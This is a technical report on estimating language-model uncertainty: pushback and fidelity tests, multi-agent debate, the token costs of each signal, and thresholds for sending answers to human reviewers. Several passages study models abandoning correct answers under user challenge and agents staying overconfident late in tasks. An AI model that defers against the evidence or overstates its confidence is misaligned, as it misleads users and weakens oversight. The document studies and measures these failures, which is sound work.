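Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the displayed answer has no effect, each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 0.25 and $I$ is 0. If the model repeats the displayed answer 90% of the time, the two matching pairs have a probability of 0.45 each and the other two 0.05 each, and $I$ is 0.53 bits. The score therefore distinguishes two cases with the same entropy. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report that its advantage over semantic entropy appears mainly when the test includes questions with several right answers.

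However, the score can't detect a self-consistent error. If the model always answers 1493, then 1493 is the only candidate to display, the next answer is also 1493, and $I$ is 0. Putting such an answer under pressure requires an alternative from outside the model's own samples.

### Removing the chosen option

UF Calibration finds the alternative in the list of options, so it works only on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Zhang give its score for an option $a$ as

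$$C(a) = (1 - U)\,F(a),$$

where $U$ is the model's uncertainty about the question, based on the entropy of its sampled choices, and $F(a)$ is the fidelity, or how firmly the model sticks to the option.

To measure fidelity, the software replaces the text of the chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and asks again. If the model had good grounds for choosing 1494, it should keep that option, because the other years are still wrong. If it switches, the software repeats the test on the new choice until the model keeps its answer. The options form a chain in the order the model chose them. Each option's fidelity within the chain is its position divided by the sum of all the positions, so the final option scores highest. $F(a)$ averages this fidelity over the chains, weighted by how many samples start each one.

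Suppose the options are 1492, 1493, 1494 and 1506, and four of five samples choose 1494 while one chooses 1493. When the model starts from 1494, it keeps that answer, so 1494 has a fidelity of 1. When it starts from 1493, it switches to 1494 and stays there, so 1493 has a fidelity of 1/3 and 1494 has 2/3. The overall fidelity of 1494 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2/3, or 0.93. The entropy is 0.72 bits out of a possible 2, so $U$ is 0.36 if it is scaled to a maximum of 1. The score for 1494 is (1 − 0.36) × 0.93, or 0.60.

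Now suppose all five samples choose 1494, so that $U$ is 0. If the model stays when the software replaces the option, the score is 1. If it moves to 1493 and stays there, the score for 1494 is 1/3. UF Calibration can therefore distinguish the two cases, which no measure of agreement could do because their votes are identical.

No user objects, so the model has nobody to defer to. However, a model may avoid an option simply because it is oddly worded, which is a separate weakness of the test.

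### Discussion, argument and tone

Other methods let several copies or versions of a model argue. DiverseAgentEntropy gives each agent a different rewording of the question, then pairs agents that disagree and lets them revise their answers. Agents that revise often count for less in the final vote. If agent $i$ revises its answer $q_i$ times over $T$ rounds, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{T - q_i + 1}{\sum_j (T - q_j + 1)}.$$

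Suppose there are five agents and four rounds. Three agents end on 1494 after 0, 0 and 1 revisions, and two end on 1493 after 3 revisions each. The unscaled weights are 5, 5, 4, 2 and 2, so 1494 gets 14/18 (0.78) of the vote, compared with 0.60 in a plain count. The weighting lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.76 bits.

Because the weights are relative, revisions matter only if some agents revise more than others and the final answers differ. If all five agents change their answers three times and end on 1494, the entropy is 0, the same as if none had changed its answer. The method therefore discards evidence of instability that could show when agreement is misleading.

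Wang and Zhang describe this method but do not test it, though they do test two related methods, CollabCalibration and ArgLLMs. In CollabCalibration, expert agents propose answers and other agents deliberate over them. In ArgLLMs, a model writes arguments for and against an answer and rates how plausible each one is. If an answer starts with a confidence of 0.9 and has one supporting argument rated 0.7 and one attacking argument rated 0.8, the attacking argument is rated 0.1 higher, so the confidence falls by 10%, to 0.81.

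On open-ended questions, CollabCalibration had an average AUROC of 0.787, about the same as the best methods that resample a single prompt. ArgLLMs had 0.721, no better than asking the model once for a confidence number. Wang and Zhang suggest that agents with minority answers give way to the majority, which can entrench a wrong consensus. They also suggest that ArgLLMs often generates arguments about side issues and carries the model's overconfidence about individual arguments into the final score.

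SteerConf uses cautious and bold prompts to put pressure on the model's stated confidence instead of its answer. On open-ended questions, its average AUROC was almost the same as that of a method without pressure, which asks for a full probability distribution five times. Each method scored higher in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. SteerConf scored more than 5 percentage points higher with the Qwen models on trivia and 9 points lower with GPT-5-mini.

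Steering can also go wrong. Under SteerConf, GPT-5-mini answered 96% of CoQA questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.44. Wang and Zhang think it overreacted to the most cautious prompt, so the score measured how well the model follows instructions about tone more than how likely it was to be wrong.

### Pressure on common misconceptions

Among the benchmark's four datasets, pressure could help most on TruthfulQA. The table gives each model's AUROC on 500 multiple-choice questions.

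| Method | Pressure | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF Calibration | Option replaced | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.879 | 0.848 |
| ArgLLMs | Opposing arguments | 0.776 | 0.759 | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| SteerConf | Tone of the request | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.729 |
| CollabCalibration | Discussion | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.754 | 0.769 |
| Two guesses, five replies | None | 0.825 | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.835 |
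| Semantic entropy, five replies | None | 0.696 | 0.710 | 0.703 | 0.659 |

UF Calibration beat semantic entropy by 14 to 19 percentage points. Since UF Calibration also uses the entropy of the samples, its fidelity test probably contributes a good deal to the improvement. This is the best sign in these results that adding pressure can improve on sampling alone.

But asking for two guesses with probabilities did almost as well as UF Calibration, without any pressure. UF Calibration was ahead on three of the four models, by at most 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error for 500 questions. Both methods make the model compare its answer with an alternative, and Wang and Zhang attribute UF Calibration's success to its use of the known options. So the comparison may matter more than the pressure. A researcher could test this by adding the fidelity score to a score that already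 combines votes and stated probabilities, and checking whether the AUROC rises.

### No study has all three signals

A brief search found no study that records sample agreement, stated confidence and resistance to an ordinary challenge for the same answers and then compares right answers with wrong ones. The closest studies each lack at least one of these elements.

| Study | Repeated samples | Stated confidence | Challenge in conversation | Right and wrong answers compared |
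|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Huang and Zhang, arithmetic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saadat and Nemzer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and Zhang | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The arithmetic experiment comes closest to answering this question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. But Huang and Zhang calculate this gap within each problem, so it covers only problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Repeated sampling would already have flagged many of those. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the problem is excluded because the model has no right answer to compare it with.

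Another part of the study avoids this limit by planting the answers. On 21 problems, the researchers gave Sonnet a full derivation as its own earlier reply, either correct or with an error in one step, and then disputed it. With two wordings of the challenge, Sonnet corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of replies and abandoned the correct one in 6% and 4%. These rates imply AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.67, so a challenge can separate correct answers from wrong ones even when both come with a full derivation. However, Sonnet might never have made the planted errors itself. A model that can do a calculation correctly can find a planted error by redoing it, but this won't help with an error the model makes every time.

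### A decisive test

A good AUROC for flips over all answers would not show that flips catch errors that agreement across samples misses. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Its samples are unanimous on 600, of which 30 are wrong, and split on 400, of which 170 are wrong. When challenged, it flips on 10% of the unanimous answers and 50% of the split ones, whether or not they are right. Overall, it flips on 44% of its wrong answers and 21.5% of its right ones, for an AUROC of 0.61. But within each group, a flip carries no information about whether the answer is right. The AUROC is above 0.5 only because the model flips more often on split answers, which are more often wrong.

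The decisive test is therefore to compare the flip rates of right and wrong answers among only those that are unanimous and highly confident. The researcher should challenge every answer in the same way, without naming an alternative, and count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip. They should ask for confidence in a separate copy of the conversation, since Huang and colleagues found that asking for it often makes models easier to persuade.

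Such a test needs many questions. Suppose that the 600 unanimous answers are also highly confident, and that the model flips on 30% of the 30 wrong ones and 10% of the 570 right ones. The gap of 20 percentage points gives an AUROC of 0.60, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 37 points. With 120 wrong answers, the interval would narrow to between 12 and 28 points. Getting that many wrong answers would take 4,000 questions of the same kind, or fewer if the questions were chosen because models often share misconceptions about them.

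Even that result would be of limited use on its own. The model would flip on 9 wrong answers and 57 right ones, so a flip would raise the estimated chance of an error from 5% to 14%.

The number of samples also matters, because a few samples can agree by luck. With only five, a challenge might appear to catch errors that sampling can't, when more samples would have shown that those answers were unstable. A fair comparison would draw additional samples using as many extra calls as the challenge needs, then count how many of the same errors they reveal.

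The test also needs a version in which the user neutrally asks the model to check its work and the model can reason for just as long. If the neutral request exposes as many errors as the objection does, the extra checking explains the result. A developer can then leave out the objection and avoid losing the right answers that models give up out of deference.

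## What does each signal cost to compute?

Asking a model to state its confidence adds almost no computation to an answer. Challenging the answer once and getting a full reply roughly doubles the computation, and drawing five samples takes five times as much as a single answer. These ratios hold for long answers to short prompts, but they change when answers are short, prompts are long, or an agent takes many steps.

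### Counting tokens

Providers charge for the tokens a model reads (input) and, at a higher rate, for the tokens it writes (output), including its reasoning. Let $P$ be the number of tokens in the prompt, $A$ in the answer, $C$ in a challenge and $R$ in the reply to it. The system draws $K$ samples or sends $M$ challenges. Each challenge makes the model read the prompt and its answer again, because a follow-up request has to contain the conversation so far.

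| Signal | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (answer alone) | $P$ | $A$ |
| Stated confidence, same reply | $P$ + about 20 | $A$ + about 10 |
| Sample agreement | $KP$ | $KA$ |
| Resistance to pushback, separate challenges | $P + M(P + A + C)$ | $A + MR$ |

If the challenges follow one another in a single conversation, each request also contains the earlier challenges and replies. This adds $\frac{M(M-1)}{2}(C+R)$ input tokens, so the input grows with the square of the number of rounds.

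Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens, each answer or reply has 2,000, and each challenge has 20. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which gives the costs below.

| What the system runs | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 500 | 2,000 | $84 |
| Answer with a stated number | 520 | 2,010 | $85 |
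| Two samples, each with a number | 1,040 | 4,020 | $169 |
| One challenge | 3,020 | 4,000 | $184 |
| Five samples | 2,500 | 10,000 | $420 |
| Four challenges in a row | 22,700 | 10,000 | $582 |

Two samples with stated confidence cost slightly less than one challenge, because the challenge includes the added cost of processing the first answer. They are also a strong alternative to pushback, because they predicted error better than eight samples using either agreement or stated confidence alone in most of the tasks that Del and colleagues tested. A 100-token reply would cut the cost of the challenge to $108, but Lee found that short replies miss most of the corrections.

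Output tokens account for most of the cost here. The balance is similar for GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-5.6 models, whose output tokens cost five or six times as much as input tokens, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. Reasoning models can also write far more than 2,000 tokens. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 per sample, and a sample of that length would cost $2.40 at the Fable price. A separate pass in which the model rereads its reasoning before rating the answer could use another 60,000. In their tests, even the largest gain in AUROC from this pass was less than 0.01 over the best way of asking for the rating in the same reply.

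### Cached prompts

When several requests begin with the same text, a provider can store its work on that text and reuse it at a discount. If writing to this cache costs $w$ times the normal input price and reading from it costs $r$ times, sending the same $P$-token prompt $K$ times costs as much as $P\,(w + (K-1)r)$ ordinary input tokens. In OpenAI's example, $w$ = 1.25 and $r$ = 0.1, so sending a prompt ten times costs 2.15 times the price of sending it once without caching, instead of 10 times. For Claude Fable 5.2, $r$ is 0.025.

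Caching doesn't reduce the cost of the 500-token prompt, because Fable 5.2 caches only prompts of at least 512 tokens. Adding 12 tokens would cut the cost of five samples from $420 to about $406. The minimum is 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later OpenAI models. Caching saves more when the prompt includes a long document, so the next table uses a 20,000-token prompt and keeps the answers at 2,000 tokens.

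| What the system runs | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | $240 | – |
| Two samples, each with a number | $481 | $365 |
| One challenge | $496 | $380 |
| Five samples | $1,200 | $616 |

With prompt caching, five samples cost about two and a half times as much as one answer, because they share the prompt, which is the expensive part. Caching saves less on a challenge, because Anthropic's cache stores the content of a request but not the model's reply. Anthropic therefore charges full price for the answer when it is sent back with the first challenge. On recent Claude models, that charge also covers the earlier reasoning, which stays in the conversation by default.

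The bill also depends on when the developer sends the requests. A cached prompt becomes available only when the first response starts, so if the developer sends all five samples at once, none of them can reuse it. If Anthropic charges each one for a cache write, the bill rises to $1,400. The developer can avoid this by sending one sample and waiting for its first words before sending the rest. OpenAI also accepts a request that prepares the cache without generating an answer. With a challenge, the cache may expire before the developer sends it. Claude's cache lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the request, so if the first answer takes four minutes, the challenge has to start within about a minute after that answer ends.

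### Delay

Samples can run in parallel, but a challenge must wait for the answer it disputes. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, a 2,000-token answer takes 20 seconds, and stating a confidence number adds a tenth of a second. One challenge with a reply of the same length brings the total to 40 seconds, and four challenges in a row bring it to 100 seconds. Four separate challenges to the same answer could run in parallel and finish in about 40 seconds.

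Five parallel samples take as long as the slowest one. If their lengths are uniformly distributed between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, the longest averages about 2,700 tokens and takes 27 seconds. The five samples cost more than twice as much as one challenge ($420 against $184), but they finish sooner because the challenge takes 40 seconds. Four challenges in a row cost more and take longer than the five samples.

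OpenAI charges half the standard price for slower batch processing and about double for its fast mode, so ten samples in a batch cost the same as five at the standard rate. Batch processing suits an audit of answers that users have already seen. Testing pushback would need two batches, because the second has to contain the answers from the first.

### Measured ratios

Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how many tokens several signals require when models sort short texts into categories. For each signal, they divided the total number of input and output tokens by the total for predicting the label alone.

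| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, reasoning | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 1.7× | 1.2× | 1.9× | 1.3× |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 2.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 1.5× |
| Four samples | 4.0× | 4.1× | 4.0× | 4.0× |
| Four samples, each with a number | 6.8× | 4.9× | 7.4× | 5.2× |

The request for confidence and the stated number make up a large share of the total computation here because the label is only a few tokens long. Reasoning lengthens every reply and shrinks that share. Where token probabilities are available, a developer can avoid most of the computation of sampling by weighting the digits of one stated number by their probabilities. This gave almost the same area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate as averaging four stated numbers (0.736 and 0.734, respectively), with a quarter of the computation.

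The price of a signal depends on the mix of input and output tokens as well as the total. In the 500-token example, a challenge uses 2.8 times as many tokens as the answer alone but costs 2.2 times as much, because more than half of the extra tokens are input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), lists the compute needed for stated confidence as 1× and for $k$ samples as $k$×. These are nominal values, and the first is accurate only when answers are long. Neither the survey's list nor the classification study includes a challenge, so the compute for pushback has to be estimated with the formula above.

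### Fewer samples through weighted votes

Stated confidence can also reduce the number of samples a system needs to choose an answer. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, have the model rate each sample and then weight the votes by the ratings. Their method, CISC, chooses

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\,\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}},$$

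where $c_i$ is the confidence in sample $i$. The constant $T$ sets how much the ratings count, and is separate from the sampling temperature. Suppose three samples give 1493 with 60% confidence and two give 1494 with 95%. With $T$ at 1, 1493 still wins narrowly. With $T$ at 0.5, 1494 wins with 57% of the weight.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models on four sets of reasoning questions. The table shows the average number of samples an ordinary vote needed to match CISC's accuracy.

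| Source of the confidence | To match 5 weighted samples | To match 10 weighted samples |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, 0–100 | 6.4 (22% saved) | 14.4 (30% saved) |
| Probability of a "correct" rating | 8.4 (41% saved) | 18.6 (46% saved) |

The larger reductions in compute require token probabilities, so many users of closed models can expect only the smaller ones. Both the larger and smaller reductions concern the accuracy of the chosen answer, so they do not show that the weighted vote is better at signaling errors.

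The best calibrated method, a plain yes-or-no rating, saved the least with ten samples. Ratings can be perfectly calibrated without helping to choose between two answers to the same question, as when a model gives every answer to an easy question 95% and every answer to a hard one 5%. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the right answer had the higher stated number only 56% of the time, compared with 62% for the probability.

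The savings also depend on each rating adding little to the cost. Taubenfeld and colleagues ask for the rating after the answer and reuse the model's computation on the preceding text, so each rating uses only about 20 input tokens and one output token. A developer who sends the rating request to Claude as a separate call pays for the model to read the answer again. In the 500-token example, five rated samples would then cost about $521 per 1,000 questions, compared with $538 for 6.4 ordinary samples, which would eliminate nearly all of the 22% saving. Asking for the rating in the same reply as the answer avoids this extra cost, but may change the answers or the ratings.

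### Grouping, arguments and labels

Measuring agreement also requires comparing the sampled answers, which adds to the cost. Grouping five free-text answers by meaning takes four comparisons when they all agree and ten when they all differ. Ten comparisons of full 2,000-token answers, each with the question, use 45,000 input tokens. For 1,000 questions, that input would cost $360 with Fable 5.2, nearly as much as the samples, but $4.50 with the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. The comparison is cheaper still if each reply ends with a short final answer.

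The question "Are you sure?" can follow any answer without preparation, but a reasoned counterargument has to be written for the specific answer it disputes. Having a second copy of Fable 5.2 read the prompt and answer and write a 300-token objection adds about $34 per 1,000 questions, including the cost of the first copy reading the objection. It also adds to the delay, because the objection must be written after the answer and before the reply.

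To set a threshold, a developer needs answers marked right or wrong. At five minutes each, marking 200 answers takes about 17 hours. If the model is right 95% of the time, those 200 contain about ten errors, which is very few for estimating how often wrong answers flip. The developer may have to repeat the work after changing the model, the prompt or the wording of the challenge. CISC also needs marked answers to choose $T$, and Taubenfeld and colleagues used a tenth of their data for this.

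Lin and colleagues used 25 to 200 labeled runs of an agent on HotpotQA to fit a correction to its stated confidence. The correction improved calibration in about three-quarters of their trials with 25 runs and in almost all of them with 200, but it did not improve the ranking at any sample size.

### Challenging a copy

A system should send its challenge in a copy of the conversation. If the challenge appeared in the original conversation, the user would see an objection they never wrote, followed by a reply that might abandon a correct answer. Hiding both messages from the user would not be enough, because the model would still read them on later turns and might build on the revised answer.

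Challenging the model in a copy of the conversation costs no more than challenging it in the original, because the request must contain the whole history either way. The developer sends the same messages with the challenge added, records whether the answer changed, and discards the exchange, so the user's next message continues from the original history. Both branches can use the same cached text if the settings stay the same. On Claude, changing the reasoning effort can make the cached conversation unusable, so a developer who lowers the effort to shorten the reply may pay more for input.

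Asking for a confidence rating after the answer requires another copy of the conversation, because the request can weaken the model's resistance to pushback. Each repeat of a challenge also requires another copy. Drawing twenty replies per challenge, as Gupta and colleagues did, would add 40,000 output tokens per question if each reply were 2,000 tokens long.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a system in which a model takes a series of actions, such as searching, running code or sending messages. Lin and colleagues point out that drawing $k$ samples at every step of a $T$-step run takes about $k \times T$ generations, not counting any computation for grouping the samples. Five samples at each of 50 steps require 250 generations.

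In a task with many steps, the model rereads a growing history at each step. Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens, and each step adds 200 tokens of output and 300 tokens of tool results. Over 50 steps, the model reads 637,500 tokens and writes 10,000. Without caching, one run costs $5.50, and drawing five samples at each step raises that to $27.50. With caching, these costs fall to about $0.80 and $2.90. Challenging the model's answer at every step doubles the number of sequential calls from 50 to 100.

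Lin and colleagues say that deployed agents tend to use signals that need little compute, such as stated confidence, and leave heavy sampling to offline tests. But stated confidence can be a poor predictor of success. On simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B's stated chance of success had an AUROC of 0.53, while a formula based only on the number of steps taken reached 0.76. For Llama 3.1 8B, the values were 0.29 and 0.77. Failing runs tended to continue towards the limit, so the step count predicted failure well without requiring extra tokens. On HotpotQA, where runs were short, the same formula ranked runs no better than stated confidence did.

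Sampling an agent's whole run more than once may be impossible on any budget. If the first run sends an email or deletes a file, the second sends another email or finds the file gone, so the two runs don't take place under the same conditions. Differences between runs also reflect chance events in the environment as well as the model's uncertainty.

The system can instead sample the next action several times before executing any of the samples, but it then needs a rule for which actions count as the same. Comparing their text is not enough, because differently written database queries may return the same results, and repeating a request may give a different result if the data has changed in between. Any challenge also has to come before the action, because the agent cannot recall an email it has already sent if it then changes its answer.

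## How should a system decide when to withhold an answer or call a human?

A system can give an answer, withhold it or pass the case to a person. The best choice depends on how likely an error is and how serious it would be.

### The basic rule

Let $r$ be the chance that the answer is wrong, $c_{\text{err}}$ the cost of a wrong answer and $c_{\text{rev}}$ the cost of a review. Giving the answer costs $r\,c_{\text{err}}$ on average. If the reviewer always catches and corrects an error, escalating costs $c_{\text{rev}}$, so the system should escalate when

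$$r\,c_{\text{err}} > c_{\text{rev}}, \quad\text{or}\quad r > \frac{c_{\text{rev}}}{c_{\text{err}}}.$$

If a review costs $4 and an error costs $20, the system should send a human any answer with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If an error costs $80, the threshold drops to 5%.

The same reasoning applies to withholding if we replace the cost of review with the cost of leaving the user without an answer. If that cost is $1, because the user can easily look up the year of a treaty, withholding is always cheaper than a $4 review. Review makes sense only when leaving the question unanswered would cost more than the reviewer's time.

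Errors in one direction can be much worse than errors in the other. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a classifier, not a language model, that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. The paper counts a missed warm day as being as bad as 100 human reviews, and a false alarm as being as bad as 3. Under the basic rule, a person should check a prediction of "safe" if its chance of error exceeds 1%, but a prediction of "warm" only if it exceeds 33%.

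Mistakes in the cost formula make the threshold wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the costs for a content moderation system from reviewers' wages and the customers lost through errors, and set the cost of a review at 0.64 times that of an error. With these costs, the basic rule would escalate only answers that are more than 64% likely to be wrong. But the paper's formula adds the cost of an error for each one the system misses and subtracts it for each one the system catches. This counts the cost of an error twice and halves the threshold to 32%.

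### Reviewers who make mistakes or run out of time

Suppose the reviewer is right with probability $a$, and a reviewer's error costs as much as the model's. Escalating then costs $c_{\text{rev}} + (1-a)\,c_{\text{err}}$, and the rule becomes

$$r > \frac{c_{\text{rev}}}{c_{\text{err}}} + (1-a).$$

With reviewers who are right 95% of the time, the two thresholds above rise from 20% to 25% and from 5% to 10%.

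Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the escalated cases. In the river study, the model was right on about 93% of the days that one policy escalated. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The simulated reviewers were equally reliable on every case, but real reviewers probably do worse on hard cases, which are the ones that a good uncertainty signal would flag for review.

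If reviewers have time for only $k$ cases, the system should send them the $k$ cases with the largest expected saving, $r\,c_{\text{err}} - c_{\text{rev}} - (1-a)\,c_{\text{err}}$, excluding any with a negative saving. With perfect reviewers and a $4 review, checking an answer with a 30% chance of a $20 error saves an expected $2, while checking one with a 10% chance of an $80 error saves $4, so the second should be reviewed first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can fix the error. When reviewers saw 20% of the outputs in its benchmark, ranking by risk alone and ranking by the value of review exposed users to about the same number of wrong answers. Ranking by the value of review left less harm after review, but that result depends on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

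Bachar and colleagues let the model give two replies for cases that need something other than an ordinary review. It can reply that the evidence is inconclusive, which sends the case to a senior reviewer, or that the moderation policy does not cover the case, which prompts a change to the policy.

### Why a cost threshold needs calibration

The basic rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs, so the probability has to be accurate. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in answers that are right only 70% of the time. If the system escalates answers whose chance of error is above 20%, it should escalate all of these, since 30% are wrong, but it escalates none because the stated chance of error is 5%.

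A fixed quota avoids this problem if all errors cost the same. A system that sends the least confident 10% of its answers to reviewers needs only the ranking, so inflated confidence doesn't change which answers it sends as long as their order stays the same. When costs vary, a quota needs calibration too. Suppose one answer has a 10% chance of a $50 error and another has a 40% chance of a $20 error. The expected losses are $5 and $8, so the second answer should be reviewed first. If the model's stated chances of error are 2% and 4%, the estimated losses are $1.00 and $0.80, and the system wrongly prioritizes the first answer.

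Better ranking doesn't guarantee lower costs either. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the river classifier's errors, which raised the AUROC from 0.869 with the classifier's own confidence to 0.889. But with perfect reviewers, the daily cost was higher with the new score, at 0.567 reviews instead of 0.416. The 1% threshold for "safe" predictions requires accurate estimates of very small risks, and the training data contained only about 100 errors.

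### Setting a threshold on marked cases

A developer can choose a threshold by collecting answers from the intended use, marking them right or wrong, and lowering the confidence threshold until the error rate among the retained answers reaches the target. The measured rate is only an estimate, so the true rate could easily be higher. If 8 of 100 retained answers are wrong, the measured rate meets a 10% target, but the upper limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval is about 13%. With 5 errors, the upper limit is about 9%, which is below the target.

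A developer needs many graded answers to verify that a system meets a strict error target. For example, showing with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes about 230 answers that the system did not withhold, all of them correct.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system of language models that judges which of two texts people would prefer, with a guaranteed limit on how often it disagrees with them. The system starts with a small model, passes the case to a stronger one if confidence is below a threshold, and abstains if the strongest model is not confident enough either. To set the thresholds, Jung, Brahman and Choi start high and lower them as long as the upper bound on the disagreement rate stays below the target.

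To estimate confidence, they prompt each judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and average the probabilities. On one dataset, this gave GPT-4 an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.550 for stated confidence and 0.642 for a single token probability. Examples with random preferences still gave 0.705, so most of the improvement in ranking on that dataset came from varying the prompt and averaging, not from imitating real people.

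Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on 500 marked cases and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data. The target was 90% agreement with people on summaries and 85% on chatbot replies. The table shows the average coverage and the share of splits in which the system met the target.

| How the threshold was set | Summaries: coverage | Summaries: target met | Chatbot: coverage | Chatbot: target met |
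|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no threshold | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, measured error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models, upper limit on error | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

When the system used the measured error rate to decide when to abstain, it met the target only about half the time, because the true rate is roughly as likely to be above the estimate as below it. Using the upper limit on the error rate instead, it met the target in about 90% of splits, as designed, with similar coverage. To get this guarantee, it had to abstain on roughly 40% of the cases.

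People agreed with the majority view 90% of the time on the cases the system judged, but only 82% on those where it abstained, so a single human reviewer would also be less reliable on the cases the system escalates.

### Conformal methods and their assumption

Conformal methods use questions with known right answers to build a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a developer has 99 such questions and wants a probability of 90%. For each question, the developer scores how poorly the right answer fits the model's output, for example as 1 minus the share of samples that give that answer, and sorts the scores from best fit to worst. For a new question, the set includes every answer that fits at least as well as the 90th score. If the new question resembles the old ones, its right answer's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places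 when ranked with the other 99, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. The system could answer when the set contains exactly one answer and escalate otherwise.

However, the 90% applies to all questions together, not to the subset the system answers. Suppose the sets miss the right answer to 100 of 1,000 questions, and the system answers only the 600 questions whose set contains a single answer. If all 100 misses are among those 600, 17% of the system's answers are wrong. Jung and colleagues' guarantee applies to the answered cases, which makes it more suitable for escalation.

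Neither kind of guarantee makes an uninformative signal informative. If, for more than 10% of questions, the right answer never appears in the samples, a 90% conformal set based on vote shares has to include every possible answer. The guarantee still holds, but the system has to escalate every question to a human.

Both methods also assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the marked ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on replies from one group of chatbots and applying them to replies from another. The system still met its target more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. But the users and the kinds of question were the same, so the test gives little evidence of how the system would perform on a new subject.

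### When the questions or prompts change

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such a move with 19 signals. It used 500 marked questions to set thresholds to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught on 1,000 trivia questions. The table gives the average gap between the target share and the share caught, in percentage points, over all possible targets.

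| Signal | Llama 3 8B: set on trivia | Llama 3 8B: set on maths | GPT-4o mini: set on trivia | GPT-4o mini: set on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 | 14.2 |
| Probability of "True" | 3.5 | 25.5 | 12.3 | 20.0 |
| Similarity between samples | 4.1 | 16.9 | 5.1 | 14.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

Stated confidence missed its targets by a wide margin even when the subject stayed the same, probably in part because models use so few confidence values. Semantic entropy worked well when the subject changed, but another measure of agreement did not, so a developer can't assume that a threshold based on sampling will work on a new subject. The gaps between target and result are reported as absolute values, so they don't show whether the system would catch too few errors or send too many right answers to reviewers.

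Typing errors and earlier chat messages made little difference to how well most signals ranked answers. An added instruction to answer confidently worsened the rankings more, especially for signals based on GPT-4o mini's token probabilities, but it affected agreement across samples less. A company that tells its chatbot to sound confident could therefore weaken its error detection without changing the model.

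A system can also check whether new cases look unfamiliar. When Yu and colleagues applied their river classifier to ten other measuring stations, its error rate ranged from 34% to 83%. Their detector flagged every day at every station as unfamiliar, so the system sent everything to reviewers. This was safe but did not help reviewers choose which cases to review first.

### When an agent's confidence becomes useful

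On a long task, a warning has to come before the agent does damage, but the agent's confidence is often least informative early on. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the task. The table shows the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, at early and late steps.

| Model | Task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
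| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions needing several searches | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions needing several searches | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Simulated household tasks | −12 | +42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Simulated household tasks | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 readings. In the household tasks, a run still going at step 45 would probably fail, but the agents' stated forecasts of success did not fall enough. Averaging over all steps can hide this problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, a single correction fitted to all steps cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

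The agents' confidence in their individual actions gave little warning of errors either. In household runs that contained an error, the first error came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama, and both models stated about 85% confidence in that action. The agents often got back to where they had been before the error, but only 8% to 10% of these runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps used up in getting back.

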